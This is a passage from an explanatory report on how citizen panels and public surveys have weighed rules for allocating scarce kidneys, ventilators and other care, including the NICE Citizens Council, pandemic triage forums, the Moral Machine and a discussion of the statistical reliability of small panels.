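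A second paper, also published in 2023, analysed the values behind the recommendations. The two papers should count as one deliberation, because they cover the same 32 people and five sessions, and Edwards's slides present their results as two levels of analysis of one event. Ten hours was short for the subject. Both sessions on the recommendations overran by at least half an hour, and four members had to leave before the vote on the third recommendation, which would have passed even if all four had opposed it.

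A more serious problem is that the researchers asked how Canada could introduce epitope matching "in a way that is fair for transplant candidates", and so took for granted that it should. Two of the kidney experts available to answer questions, Paul Keown and Ruth Sapir-Pichhadze, were also co-authors of the study and work on epitope matching. Patients, ethicists and officials helped to prepare the materials, and the members added conditions of their own. But the 30 votes for the first recommendation would be stronger evidence if the panel had also heard from a specialist who opposed the change.

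### Did the Canadian panel change anything?

There is no sign that Canada has changed its allocation rule as a result. Genome BC (2024), which funds genetics research, announced in May 2024 that an epitope-matching programme led by Keown would be tested in British Columbia. Genome Canada's *Prospective epitope matching for renal transplant patients in British Columbia* lists the project as active, with about $5.9 million in funding. Sherwood, Günther and colleagues (2026), in *Simulation of prospective PIRCHE-II molecular matching in Canada*, still describe waiting time as the main factor in Canadian allocation. They cite the public's support for matching but think substantial work is needed before anyone considers introducing it.

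The researchers' simulation shows how much the panel had left to the experts. They simulated a year of kidney allocation, first by waiting time within each blood group and then by giving each kidney to the patient with the best match. In the run they traced patient by patient, 389 people received a kidney under the first method whose match across five genes was among the worst quarter. When kidneys went to the best match on all five genes, 346 of those 389 had no transplant by the end of the year. When matching used a single gene, DQB1, the equivalent figure was 140 out of 383.

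The model was deliberately simple and had none of the safeguards the panel wanted, so a real system would probably disadvantage fewer patients. Still, the number of genes to match, a seemingly technical choice, made a large difference to how many patients lost their place. The panel met more than four years before these results came out, so it could not have discussed them.

### The NICE Citizens Council

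England has the longest experience of asking a lay panel about principles for scarce treatment. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) decides which treatments the English health service should fund, and in 2002 it set up a Citizens Council to advise on the moral questions involved. The council had 30 members. NICE advertised for volunteers and chose a group that broadly reflected the population. The council therefore resembled a mini-public in its make-up, but its selection did not begin with a random draw. Members served for up to three years, and about a third left each year. They met for a few days at a time to hear witnesses and discuss a question NICE had set.

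One of the council's first questions was whether a patient's age should affect NICE's decisions. The council answered that health is not worth more at one age than at another, and that NICE should not favour people because of social roles they have at a certain age, such as bringing up children. Age could count if it helped predict a treatment's benefits or harms. The council therefore rejected both the fair innings view and the Seattle committee's preference for parents. NICE's guidelines on social value judgements were similar, and allowed its advisers to refer to age only for reasons such as evidence that patients of different ages respond differently to treatment.

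In 2006 the council considered the "rule of rescue", the impulse to spend whatever it takes to save an identifiable person who is about to die. Most members wanted NICE to allow for it in exceptional cases, though a minority objected. NICE declined, reasoning in its 2008 guidelines that spending money on a rescue takes it from other patients, who are anonymous and have nobody to argue for them.

NICE was free to do this because the council only gave advice. NICE's reason was good, and a minority of the council also had doubts about rescue. But NICE adopted an answer that fitted its existing methods and rejected one that would have disrupted them. If an organisation does this often, people may reasonably question the panel's purpose.

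NICE has since replaced the standing council with NICE Listens, a programme that recruits a new group of people for each topic. New recruits have less time to absorb the organisation's way of thinking, but they have to learn the subject from the beginning.

### Principles, conditions and named patients

Some of the Seattle members found individual cases easier than principles. The minister doubted that he had any right to choose, yet he told Alexander that the correct decision had seemed quite clear to him each time. The surgeon slept better after a committee case than after a decision about one of his own patients. Their confidence is not much evidence that they chose well, because the files described each person's job, church and children, and the members' reactions to these details followed their own backgrounds.

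Panels seem to do better when they discuss what should count and what protections patients need. Neither the Canadian panel nor the English council had to consider a particular patient's church attendance or marriage prospects. The Canadian members understood that better matching could hurt people who were hard to match, and they asked for an exception for those whose health was failing. The English council distinguished between using age as a medical predictor and using it as a measure of worth, and NICE could apply that distinction to many treatments.

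The comparison is an imperfect test because Seattle's committee was badly designed in other ways too. A balanced panel with good evidence might choose between named patients more fairly than those seven people did, but choosing between named patients would still be a poor way to write a rule. The man who came to the meeting with his lawyer won an exception to the age limit, while the limit still applied to people who did not come.

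General principles have the opposite weakness of leaving the weights open. "High, but not absolute, priority" could mean 30% of a kidney score or 80%, and as the lung score showed, a change of five percentage points can decide which of two patients gets the organ. Some Canadian members thought clinicians and officials should settle such details. That makes sense for laboratory methods, but a weight also determines how much longer one patient must wait so that another's kidney will last. Members could judge that for themselves if someone showed them how many people would still be waiting after a year under each of several possible weights.

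## What have mini-publics decided about pandemic triage?

A triage protocol is a written procedure for deciding who gets treatment when there is not enough for everyone who needs it. Between 2012 and 2022, researchers in Maryland, London and Canada asked groups of people what such a protocol should contain. The London and Canadian organisers chose a roughly representative mix of residents, while the Maryland organisers took volunteers, so the Maryland forums count as mini-publics only loosely.

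In all three places, participants first tried to avoid the choice. Marylanders asked whether someone could build more ventilators or whether patients could share them. Londoners wanted more funding or to leave the decision to doctors. Canadians proposed investing in the health system. Increasing supply did end the need to choose between dialysis patients, but it cannot help a hospital that has one free ventilator tonight. The organisers had to keep bringing participants back to that situation.

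### Maryland's forums on ventilators

A team led by Johns Hopkins University held 15 half-day forums across Maryland between May 2012 and May 2014. In total, 324 people took part (Biddison, Gwon and colleagues, 2018, *Scarce Resource Allocation During Disasters*). Eight forums were for the public and seven were for people who worked in health care or disaster response. The team separated the two groups so that lay people would not defer to the professionals.

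The organisers could not afford random sampling, so they advertised in newspapers, on the radio and on Craigslist, and approached colleges and religious institutions. They offered lay participants a gift card worth $50 to $100. Sixty-three percent of the lay participants had a college degree.

Participants read about an imaginary influenza pandemic, then met in groups of five to nine. They spent an hour discussing who should get a ventilator and 45 minutes discussing whether staff should ever take one from a patient who needs it to survive and give it to another patient. A panel of experts answered factual questions but was told not to share moral opinions. At the end, participants rated six principles.

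| Principle: give priority to | Lay participants who would use it first | Professionals who would use it first | All who would use it often or always |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those most likely to survive the current illness | 35.3% | 22.5% | 71.1% |
| Those likely to live longest after recovery | 29.3% | 54.9% | 56.3% |
| Those of particular value to others in a pandemic | 19.3% | 12.7% | 48.1% |
| Those who arrive first | 12.0% | 4.2% | 21.1% |
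| Those who have lived through fewer stages of life | 3.3% | 2.8% | 29.5% |
| The winners of a lottery | 0.7% | 2.8% | 4.2% |

The professionals would probably have built a rule around life-years, while lay people narrowly favoured saving the most lives. Neither group thought one principle was enough. "Value to others" was also less popular than it looks, because some people applied it to workers responding to the pandemic and others to people who could rebuild society afterwards.

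Biddison and colleagues published only the post-discussion versions of these rankings, so readers cannot tell whether discussion changed them. For the question about removing ventilators, however, about 245 people answered both before and after discussion, and 122 of them changed their minds. By the end, 58% of lay participants and 79% of professionals accepted that staff should sometimes remove one. The question matters because if nobody may remove a ventilator, any protocol becomes first come, first served once all the machines are in use.

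Participants' preferences differed by race, which the overall figures don't show. After the researchers adjusted for age, sex and location, the odds of a Black participant wanting to use life-years often or always were about a third of a white participant's. For first come, first served, the odds were 2.4 times as high. The sample was too small for a robust comparison of ethnic groups, but such a difference has an obvious explanation, since counting future years works against people whose lives poverty and discrimination have already shortened.

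Lay participants worried that hospitals would repeat familiar inequalities, such as those between insured and uninsured patients. But some wanted prisoners or undocumented immigrants to wait behind people they considered more deserving.

### From the forums to a hospital plan

Funding delays held up the plan that came out of the forums, the *Maryland Framework for the Allocation of Scarce Life-sustaining Medical Resources* (Daugherty-Biddison, Gwon and colleagues, 2017). In *Getting Real* (2021), Elson, Gwon and colleagues explain that some of the drafters' choices departed from the forums' results.

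The drafters dropped "value to others", although it had come third. Bioethicists generally think society should protect frontline workers, but not by giving them a better triage score. The drafters made one exception, giving pregnant women extra priority on the grounds that a mother is of value to her newborn.

The drafters also gave life-years a much smaller role than the rankings suggested. Among all participants, life-years received the most first choices, 38% compared with 31% for surviving the current illness. But the drafters lowered a patient's priority because of other illnesses only if those illnesses left the patient less than a year to live. They set this limit because participants had worried about people whose lives had been shortened by racism and poor health care, a concern that a count of votes would have missed.

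Age served as a tie-breaker, with people under 50 first and those 85 or older last. If patients were still tied, a lottery or their order of arrival decided between them.

Maryland never endorsed the triage plan that hospitals drafted from the 2017 framework. In March 2020, four large hospital systems, soon joined by a fifth, began turning the framework into a working plan. Together they ran about half the state's hospitals. They sent drafts to the governor's office, hoping for an order that would apply the plan statewide and protect doctors who followed it from liability. The Maryland Attorney General had advised in 2015 that a court would probably let the governor adopt criteria for allocating ventilators in a declared emergency, but the governor put the plan on hold until the situation called for it.

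As a result, some hospitals had no copy. Elson and colleagues describe a chaplaincy director at a small hospital on Maryland's Eastern Shore who searched at length for instructions on what to do if supplies ran out. Participants in the forums had asked for rules that everyone would know in advance.

The hospital systems later negotiated a common version with an ethics network and two advocacy groups, Disability Rights Maryland and Justice in Aging. The result was the Maryland Healthcare Ethics Committee Network's *Allocation of Scarce Medical Resources in a Pandemic* (2022). The plan gives a patient 1 to 4 points for organ failure, based on her SOFA score, and 3 more if another severe illness will probably kill her before she leaves hospital. It subtracts one point if she is pregnant. The patient with the lowest total gets the ventilator. If Owen's SOFA score is 6 and Ruth's is 10, he has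 1 point and she has 2, so he gets it.

The plan no longer uses age to break ties. If two patients have equal scores, the triage team looks again at who is more likely to survive, and then draws lots. In one of the plan's sample cases, a 52-year-old gets priority over a 24-year-old whose organs are failing more severely.

The forums' influence on this plan is hard to measure. The plan gives priority to survival, as lay participants wanted, but most expert guidance did too. The credit for pregnancy can be traced to the 2017 framework's treatment of "value to others". But the final tie-breaker for ventilators is a lottery, which 82% of participants had said hospitals should never or rarely use.

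### Four workshops in London

King's College London hired the polling company Ipsos MORI to run four two-hour workshops on Zoom in August and September 2020, between the first two waves of COVID-19. The company recruited 25 residents of Lambeth and Southwark, using quotas for gender, age, ethnicity, education and social class (Carroll, Juliette and Cooper, 2020, *Resource allocation, age and COVID-19*). Three dropped out before the start, leaving 22. Relatives sat beside some of the older participants to help with the technology and the discussion.

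The researchers wanted to know whether age should affect who gets intensive care. In short videos, they presented four principles:

- Fair innings, which favours younger people.
- "Life projects", which favours people of about 16 to 45, who have formed plans but have had little time to carry them out.
- Maximising life-years.
- An egalitarian principle, which ignores personal characteristics and relies on either order of arrival or a lottery.

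Participants applied these principles to invented patients. Angelica, 15, has muscular dystrophy and will live to 25 at most. Mary, 50, can expect to reach 83 and arrives at the hospital slightly earlier. Fair innings favours Angelica, while life-years and order of arrival favour Mary.

In *Should age matter in COVID-19 triage?*, Kuylen, Kim and colleagues (2021) report that participants firmly rejected fair innings and life projects from the outset. They thought age revealed too little about a person's health and that older people's lives mattered just as much. Several pointed out that many people finally start their projects when they retire. In the surveys, however, six of the 24 people who answered before the first workshop chose one of the two age-based options, and two of 21 still did at the end.

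Participants were also wary of maximising life-years because they doubted that doctors could predict how long anyone would live. They instead proposed a principle that was not on the list, which was to save as many lives as possible regardless of how long those people might live.

The surveys cannot confirm this preference because the questionnaire had no option for saving the most lives. The number choosing "longest life expectancy" rose from two of 24 to 12 of 21, which appears to contradict the preference, but some people seem to have picked it as the nearest option. One participant chose it but wrote that the highest priority should be patients "most likely to survive treatment". Others did mean life-years. Carroll and colleagues note in their fuller account that participants still saw some value in saving years as well as lives.

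### Is there a real difference between lives and life-years?

Kuylen and colleagues defend the participants' distinction against the philosopher Julian Savulescu and others. Older COVID-19 patients are less likely to survive, so a rule based on survival already disadvantages them. Savulescu and others argue that if this is acceptable, hospitals have no reason not to consider life expectancy too.

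Kuylen and colleagues reply that life expectancy is tied to age much more closely, since being older almost means being closer to death. They add that a person either survives or does not, whereas the number of years they have left can vary. Someone who values all lives equally can therefore want to save more lives without thinking that a longer life counts for more.

The second reply seems stronger because it does not depend on age. Counting life-years does not always favour the young, since it would put Ruth ahead of Owen.

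Kuylen (2021) argues in *Does the public think age matters in COVID-19 triage?*, a short article about the study, that consultations like this could lead academics to rethink the debate. Twenty-two people from two boroughs are too few to show what Britain thinks. But the quality of an argument does not depend on how many people make it, and these participants found the distinction without help from the videos.

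### Three values and no rule

The London participants did not agree on a single rule. By the third workshop they were combining principles in three ways:

- Save those with the best prospects, unless two patients are similar, in which case take the one who arrived first or consider quality of life.
- Take whoever arrived first, unless that person has very little chance of surviving.
- Put the most vulnerable first, unless their chances are very low.

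Kuylen and colleagues see three values behind these proposals: efficiency, equality and vulnerability. They recommend putting efficiency first and moderating it with the other two, and they describe this as a consensus. Carroll and colleagues write that the group reached no consensus, although nobody seemed to find any of the three approaches unacceptable. The two accounts are compatible, because people can share several concerns and still disagree about which should take priority.

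The case of Ruth and Owen shows how much was left to decide. Owen would probably have priority under the best-prospects rule. Ruth would have priority under the arrival rule, since her chance of recovery is 50%, and under the vulnerability rule, since she is older and sicker.

Participants disagreed most sharply about vulnerability. Some wanted to start with the people least likely to survive, provided treatment could still save them. Others thought this would waste beds. Participants also wanted hospitals to be open about their policy but feared the press would describe it as "culling the old".

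Most participants wanted guidance that teams of doctors could depart from, and they did not want one doctor to decide alone. Support for a single national approach fell from 13 of 22 people after the second workshop to eight of 21 at the end, while support for local approaches rose from five to 11. Only two people by then wanted individual professionals to make their own choices.

### Survival cut-offs in Quebec and Ontario

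During the first wave of COVID-19, the Canadian provinces of Quebec and Ontario both wrote triage protocols for intensive care. In 2022, Bouthillier, Farmer and colleagues asked the public about these finished protocols for *Public perspectives on COVID-19 triage protocols for access to critical care* (2024).

Under both protocols, doctors estimate a patient's risk of dying within 12 months of the critical illness. As the shortage worsens, the province moves through three levels. At the first, people with a risk above 80% do not get intensive care. The limit falls to 50% at the second level and 30% at the third. Owen's risk is about 20%, so he would qualify at all three levels. Ruth's is at least 50%, so she would qualify at the first level, be at or above the limit at the second and be excluded at the third. How long either might live after those 12 months does not affect the decision.

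The organisers recruited through the website of the polling firm Leger Opinion. Calderon Ramirez, Farmer and colleagues report 399 applications in *Assessing the Quality of an Online Democratic Deliberation*. An independent institute, the Institut du Nouveau Monde, excluded anyone who worked in health or social care and chose 30 people each from Quebec and Ontario, drawing at random until the groups were diverse enough. Twenty people from Quebec and 27 from Ontario took part, in French and English. They spent a full Saturday learning from experts and the next Saturday morning deliberating, including an hour and a half in small groups.

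The organisers asked whether first come, first served, a triage protocol or random selection was the best way to allocate intensive care in an extreme pandemic, and what would make a protocol acceptable. One Quebec participant, seeing no ideal answer, suggested letting artificial intelligence decide, because a person who has to choose "leaves room for biases". This was one remark among 47 people, so it is weak evidence of public opinion. The suggestion also doesn't settle what priorities an AI system should follow, and the system could have biases of its own.

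Once the organisers had ruled out ways to avoid the choice, most participants supported a protocol that gave priority to those with the best chance of survival. They thought it would save more lives, prevent chaos and spare staff from having to decide based on emotion. For the sake of fairness, they also wanted to correct the rule's effects on disadvantaged groups. Opinions on first come, first served varied, and several people would use it only after considering chances of survival. Few liked the lottery, but many could accept it as a last resort because it was neutral and easy to apply.

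Participants split over three kinds of patient:

- **Unvaccinated people.** Some thought that people who had refused a vaccine had been reckless and should have lower priority. One who held this view would have exempted Indigenous people, who had reason to distrust the government. Opponents replied that hospitals treat drunk drivers, and that doctors should not have to investigate how a patient came to be ill.
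- **Pregnant women.** Supporters of priority counted two lives or pointed to the mother's role as a carer. Neither province's protocol gave pregnant women priority.
- **Disadvantaged groups.** Some Ontarians wanted to put Indigenous patients first because of past and present mistreatment. One objected that this was a political wrong, which the country should put right by other means.

Participants' most prominent condition for accepting a triage protocol was that it become law or official policy before a crisis. They also wanted it to be simple and the same in every hospital, and they wanted hospitals to explain it to the public and keep caring for patients who did not get a bed.

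Bouthillier and colleagues describe levels of support in words such as "most", without counts. Their published themes do not include a judgment on whether 80%, 50% and 30% were the right limits, although these limits determine who is excluded. Many of the authors had also helped to design or run the protocols, and they write that hearing participants share their concerns reassured them. They took precautions against influencing the result, such as having the institute run the discussions and requiring experts in the two provinces to agree on matching presentations. It would still be useful for a team with no stake in the protocols to repeat the exercise.

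### How well did the Canadian process work?

Members of the same research team evaluated the process in a separate study. Forty-six of the 47 participants filled in a questionnaire afterwards. Of these, 45 felt respected, 45 thought everyone had an equal chance to speak, and all 46 were satisfied with what they had learned.

Forty-one participants said their views on the clinical criteria had changed (14 "totally", 19 "partially" and 8 "somewhat"). The researchers did not ask the same questions beforehand, so these self-reports cannot be compared with earlier answers. In written comments, one Quebecer who had completely opposed triage protocols now considered them necessary, while another who had initially favoured them now thought they mainly benefited health workers.

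Calderon Ramirez and colleagues also measured how evenly people spoke, using an index economists use to measure market concentration. They squared each person's share of the contributions, added the squares and rescaled the total so that 0 meant perfect equality and 1 meant one person did all the talking. Quebec scored 0.035 and Ontario 0.033.

These scores suggest that nobody dominated the discussions, but the index hardly changes when some people stay silent. If five people in a group of 20 said nothing and the other 15 spoke equally, it would still be below 0.02. Fourteen of the 47 participants gave no opinion in the small groups, though some of them spoke at other times. People who keep quiet may agree with the rest, or may hold a view they don't want to defend in front of strangers.

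### How much did the question matter?

| | Maryland | London | Quebec and Ontario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 324, over 15 forums | 22 | 47, in two groups |
| Time per person | 4 to 5 hours | 8 hours | About 12 hours, mostly training |
| Options on offer | Six principles | Four principles, two of them about age | First come, first served; a protocol; random selection |
| Best chance of survival | Lay participants' top choice | Wide support, though not on the list | Majority support |
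| Life-years | Professionals' top choice | Doubts in discussion, more support in the survey | Not on the list |
| Priority for the young | First choice of 3% | Firm rejection as a main principle | A tie-breaker in Quebec's protocol only |
| First come, first served | First choice of 12% of lay participants | Acceptable to many, with conditions | Mixed views |
| Lottery | 82% would never or rarely use it | Rejection | Last resort |
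| Room for discretion | Clear rules, with some flexibility | Guidance for teams of doctors | One protocol for all, preferably in law |

Support for saving the most lives is the most robust result because it appeared under three different questions. The London group was small, but its evidence is valuable because participants added the principle themselves. The Canadian evidence is weaker because the only alternatives to a protocol were order of arrival and chance, so choosing a protocol largely meant prioritizing survival.

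Dislike of lotteries also appeared everywhere, even after hours of discussion.

Differences in wording may explain much of the apparent disagreement over life-years. Maryland's organisers described the principle as favouring those likely to live longest after recovery, given their other illnesses. The London video explained that it would usually favour younger people, and gave the example of a rule refusing intensive care to anyone over 70. People who dislike age limits would react worse to that version. Much of the remaining gap comes from Maryland's professionals, because its lay participants, like the Londoners, preferred survival to life-years.

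The setting may also explain why the two groups differed on discretion. London's organisers told participants that Britain had no specific government guidelines, and asked them to imagine a doctor making a rapid decision at the bedside. The Canadians studied existing protocols and came to see strict rules as protection against bias. This disagreement matters for automated systems because software could apply the uniform protocol the Canadians wanted, while the Londoners' approach would require doctors who could overrule the software.

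However, question wording cannot explain disagreements within a single group. Black and white Marylanders answered the same questionnaire, and the Canadians who argued about vaccination had all attended the same training.

### Did any protocol change?

Only Maryland's forums clearly informed a plan that hospitals could use, and that plan was heavily revised before 2022. Disability and age advocates pressed for some of the changes, including removing the age tie-breaker. Disabled people have also challenged triage rules in court elsewhere, so public support would not have settled the matter.

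There is no sign that the London workshops changed a protocol. Ipsos MORI told participants that their views would go to ethics forums at local hospitals and to policymakers, but would not be put into effect immediately. The Canadian deliberation took place about two years after officials wrote the protocols. Bouthillier and colleagues present its results as lessons for the next pandemic and report no revision to either province's rules. They suggest more research on how a protocol could take account of pregnancy.

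## What does deliberation add to a survey of public opinion?

A survey costs less than a mini-public and can reach far more people. If surveys and juries produced the same answers, an agency that only wanted to know the public's views would have little reason to bring 20 people together for several days.

### The Moral Machine

The Moral Machine, a website that opened in June 2016, is by far the largest survey of tragic tradeoffs. It shows visitors a driverless car whose brakes have failed. The car can stay on course and kill one group or swerve and kill another, and visitors click on the outcome they prefer. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018), who built the site, report in *The Moral Machine experiment* that more than two million people in 233 countries and territories made 39.61 million of these choices.

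The accidents differed in nine ways. Six concerned who was in danger: humans or pets, more people or fewer, young or old, men or women, fit or unfit, and people of high or low social status. The other three were whether pedestrians were crossing legally, whether the potential victims were pedestrians or passengers, and whether the car had to swerve.

The researchers separated the factors using conjoint analysis, which estimates how much one factor changes a group's chance of survival, averaged over all the others. Being young rather than old raised that chance by 49 percentage points, which means visitors who had to choose between the two saved the younger group about three times out of four.

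The other strong preferences were for saving humans over animals and more lives over fewer. Almost half a million visitors answered questions about themselves, and none of the six characteristics the researchers examined, such as income and religion, reversed any preference. Countries differed more. The preference for saving the young was much weaker in a cluster that included Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and much stronger in a mainly Latin American cluster.

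With so many answers, chance error is negligible, but the visitors had chosen to play an online game about driverless cars, so they may not represent the wider public. Awad and colleagues acknowledge this and warn policymakers not to treat the results as conclusive evidence of what societies want.

The cases were also unrealistic because the site told visitors exactly who would die. Edmond Awad told Inside Science that similar tradeoffs will still emerge over millions of real situations, since either more cyclists or more passengers will die. That is a good reason to study the problem, but the site's questions did not cover small shifts in risk. Someone who would save a child from certain death might not want every car to shift a tiny risk from children to pensioners.

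A popular rule can also conflict with a principle that a country has already adopted. In 2017 a German ethics commission ruled out distinguishing between victims by personal features such as age. Awad and colleagues do not think governments must follow the majority, but they expect a strong backlash the first time a car sacrifices children.

### When equal treatment is an option

Visitors to the Moral Machine could not say that a self-driving car should ignore a victim's age or sex. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) tested how much this mattered by asking 2,352 people in the United States and Britain how carmakers should program the cars. One group had to choose which kind of person to save, and 87.7% chose women over men. A second group could also choose to treat both equally, and 97.9% did. About 80% wanted equal treatment for children and elderly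 people.

Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) responded in *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* that the wording had made equality too attractive. The first two options mentioned killing, whereas the third mentioned only treating lives equally. When Bigman and Gray reworded the third option to say that the car would still decide whom to kill, but without considering personal features, support fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half the questions. Even so, 92.6% wanted the car to ignore sex.

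The Moral Machine team also had unpublished data from a page that visitors could open after the game, which had a slider for each factor. Setting a slider to its midpoint meant that the factor should not count. Of the 585,531 visitors who moved at least one slider, most still favoured the young but now wanted to ignore social status, although their earlier choices had favoured people of higher status. The sliders are imperfect evidence because each one started at an estimate based on the visitor's earlier choices, and that starting position may have influenced where people left it.

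A large majority wants age either to count or to be ignored, depending on the question. Surveying more people would not resolve this conflict, but a panel could at least notice it and discuss what equal treatment means when the car has to hit somebody.

### Surveys about kidneys and ventilators

*Healthcare professional and community preferences in deceased donor kidney allocation* (Sypek, Howell and colleagues, 2021) reports a stated-preference survey by an Australian team. Such surveys infer how people weigh factors from the choices they make. The team recruited 206 healthcare professionals and 1,237 members of the public, of whom 1,082 finished. Participants saw a series of short lists drawn from 29 principles for allocating donated kidneys and marked the most and least important principle in each list. The researchers converted the answers into scores from 0 to 100, separately for the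 two groups.

| Principle | Public's score | Professionals' score |
|---|---|---|
| Priority for those who have waited longest | 100 | Not among the top six |
| Priority for people who are hard to match | 94.5 | Not among the top six |
| Priority for the sickest | About 94 | Not among the top six |
| Best quality of life after transplant | 93.2 | 87.0 |
| Longest survival overall | 89.3 | 93.0 |
| Longest-lasting kidneys to those likely to live longest | Not among the top six | 100 |

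The public put fairness first and the professionals put benefit first, so a committee of specialists could easily write a rule that most people would not choose. But the public also gave survival a high score, so the gap between the two groups is smaller than it looks.

An average can also hide disagreement within the public. Sypek and colleagues found three groups with different priorities. About 29% cared most about equal treatment, 42% about helping the worst-off, and 30% about young people and survival. A formula based on the average might satisfy none of these groups.

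Respondents got no explanation of what each principle would mean in practice, and 70% said they knew little or nothing about transplants. In their comments, many said they felt unqualified and wanted doctors to decide. The Seattle minister had similar doubts about his right to choose, but the survey's respondents had no chance to learn more.

Chan, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2022) ran two British surveys for *Which features of patients are morally relevant in ventilator triage?* In June 2020 they asked 525 people to name features that doctors should and should not consider. Age was the feature people most often said doctors should consider, at 81%. That November and December, another 505 people rated 30 features on a scale from strongly against a patient to strongly in favour. Only 21% thought being older should count against a patient, and on average people slightly favoured older patients.

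The two results are compatible. Many people in the first survey mentioned age because they thought it predicted recovery, and the instructions had used age as an example, which probably brought it to mind. An official who read only the first survey could still have drawn the wrong conclusion about Ruth.

In the second survey, 86% of respondents favoured pregnant patients and 57% favoured people with dependants. Violent criminals and people who had caught COVID-19 through needless risks received negative ratings. Only 51% thought a low chance of survival should count against a patient, and 28% thought it should count in the patient's favour. The pandemic panels gave much clearer support to saving those most likely to survive. Discussion may explain the difference, but the survey's format may too. Respondents rated one feature at a time, so they could be generous to a patient with poor prospects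 without seeing who would lose the ventilator.

### Weight-loss surgery in Australia

Comparing different surveys and panels cannot show what deliberation changes, because the questions differ as well. A team in Australia therefore gave jurors and the wider public the same questionnaire about who should get weight-loss surgery first. Public hospitals could not offer the surgery to everyone likely to benefit.

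One jury of 17 people met for three days in Brisbane, and another of 12 met for one day in Adelaide. Of the 29 jurors, 28 completed a questionnaire both before and after their jury met. The questionnaire described 18 pairs of imaginary patients who differed in seven respects, including age, severity of obesity and whether they had kept to a diet and exercise plan. A control group of 21 people also answered it twice but attended no jury, and another 1,994 members of the public answered it once.

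Every group ranked commitment to diet and exercise first, and age made no clear difference in any group. Before the juries met, the jurors ranked the criteria in the same order as the public. The only change afterwards was that patients who already had illnesses caused by obesity moved up from third to second, swapping places with patients who had very severe obesity.

Even this change may not be due to deliberation, because the control group swapped the same two criteria in the opposite direction. The jurors did change more of their individual answers, keeping the same answer in an average of 12.5 of the 18 pairs, compared with 14.4 for the control group. Their choices also followed the criteria more systematically after the jury. But when the questionnaire repeated a pair, only 61% of jurors gave a consistent answer, compared with 90% of the control group. The researchers suggested that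 jurors might have been tired, or more aware of how close some of the choices were.

A survey on this subject would have produced nearly the same priorities at a lower cost. The result is hard to extend to ventilators because the study was small, the researchers did not assign people to the juries at random, and the criteria were less divisive than age or blame. In an earlier study, Dolan and colleagues found that people who had wanted to give smokers, heavy drinkers and users of illegal drugs lower priority no longer wanted to after discussion. But the Canadian triage panels stayed divided over unvaccinated patients even after discussion.

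### The Dutch panel

In the Netherlands, 24 people spent three weekends in the autumn of 2017 discussing what the country's basic health insurance should cover. They considered eight cases, including hip replacements for elderly people and an expensive drug for a rare disease. These were mostly choices about money, so they were more like deciding how many ventilators to buy than choosing between Ruth and Owen.

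Reckers-Droog (2021) explains in her thesis, *Giving Weight to Equity*, how researchers measured the effect. Before and after the panel, each member sorted the same 35 statements from strongest agreement to strongest disagreement. The researchers then looked for people who had sorted them in similar ways, a technique called Q methodology. They found three viewpoints each time:

| Before the panel | After the panel |
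|---|---|
| Health care is a right, and only need should set priorities | Less opposition to setting priorities, and more concern about costs |
| Resources are scarce, and the size of the health gain matters | The same, with stronger support for patients paying part of the cost |
| Help people in need, especially the young and those with families | A new viewpoint that stressed cost-effectiveness and patient characteristics such as age |

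Support for equal access and for priority by need and health gain stayed stable. In *How does participating in a deliberative citizens panel … influence the views of participants?*, Reckers-Droog, Jansen and colleagues (2020) judged views before and after the panel to be "to a large extent similar". The study had no control group, so some of the change in views could have happened without deliberation, as it did in Australia.

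*The Dutch Citizen Forum on Public Reimbursement of Healthcare* (Jansen, Baltussen and colleagues, 2020) reports interviews with eight of the members. Most of them at first thought the government was wrong not to pay for all basic care, and some thought it had enough money to do so. By the end, all eight accepted that the budget could not cover everything. They attributed the change to each other's arguments and personal experiences.

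Personal stories did not always make members more rigorous. One woman said other members' stories had persuaded her that a doctor's opinion could be enough when there was no scientific evidence that a treatment worked. That may be kinder to patients, but it could also lead an insurer to pay for useless treatment.

Bijlmakers, Jansen and colleagues report in *Increasing the Legitimacy of Tough Choices in Healthcare Reimbursement* that panel members disagreed about the relative importance of their criteria and found it difficult to trade one off against another. An automated system needs this weighing of criteria more than any other part of the panel's task.

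As members came to accept limits, their views also moved away from those of their fellow citizens. A Dutch population survey, *Who should receive treatment?*, found that the most common view was that everyone has an equal right to health care. A panel that learns something no longer exactly represents a public that has not learned it. A government that wants to know what people think now should therefore use a survey. A panel is better evidence of what they might think after several days of study, provided another panel would have reached a similar conclusion.

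### How far can one panel's result be trusted?

Chance alone makes small panels unreliable as measures of opinion. For a simple random sample of n people, the 95% margin of error for a view held by a share p of the population is approximately

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n).

The margin is widest when opinion is evenly split.

| People | Typical case | Margin, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 22 | The London triage workshops | 21 |
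| 150 | A large citizens' assembly | 8 |
| 500 | A deliberative poll or a modest survey | 4 |

If 11 of 22 people support a rule, the true level of public support could easily be anywhere from 29% to 71%. Quotas can reduce this error somewhat when opinions differ by age or education. But the range doesn't account for differences between people who volunteer and people who decline.

The formula also assumes that each person's answer is independent of the others. This is reasonable before a panel meets but less reasonable afterwards, because members have heard the same witnesses and may have followed the same persuasive speaker. A second panel of similar people could have had a different speaker and moved the other way.

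Statisticians can allow for this by calculating an effective sample size. If n people sit in panels of m members, and r is the correlation between the answers of two members of the same panel, the effective size is

n / (1 + (m − 1)r).

Suppose r is 0.1, a figure invented for illustration. An assembly of 150 then gives as much information about what a deliberating public would conclude as about nine independent people, and the margin of error grows from 8 points to 32. Ten separate panels of 15 would give as much information as about 62 independent people, with a margin of 12 points. For this purpose, running several small panels is better than enlarging one.

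Criminal trials provide an example, although juries are under more pressure to agree than mini-publics are. *3D-printed models in the courtroom* describes four mock juries that heard the same case. Each was unanimous, but two voted to convict and two to acquit. All but three of the jurors who gave a personal view thought the defendant was guilty, so the verdicts depended largely on whether each group thought the evidence was strong enough to convict. Someone who watched only one of these juries would have seen complete agreement and no sign that another jury might disagree.

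Results can look much steadier when researchers combine many groups. In *Case Order Effects in Legal Decision-Making*, participants judged a case like that of Dudley and Stephens, two shipwrecked sailors whom an English court convicted in 1884 of murdering a cabin boy for food. Of the 29 people who decided alone, 72% chose guilty, as did 72% of the 85 people who discussed the case in 15 groups, so discussion had no visible effect on the average. However, the statistical test treated the 85 people as independent, and an average over 15 groups does not show how much any one group differed from it.

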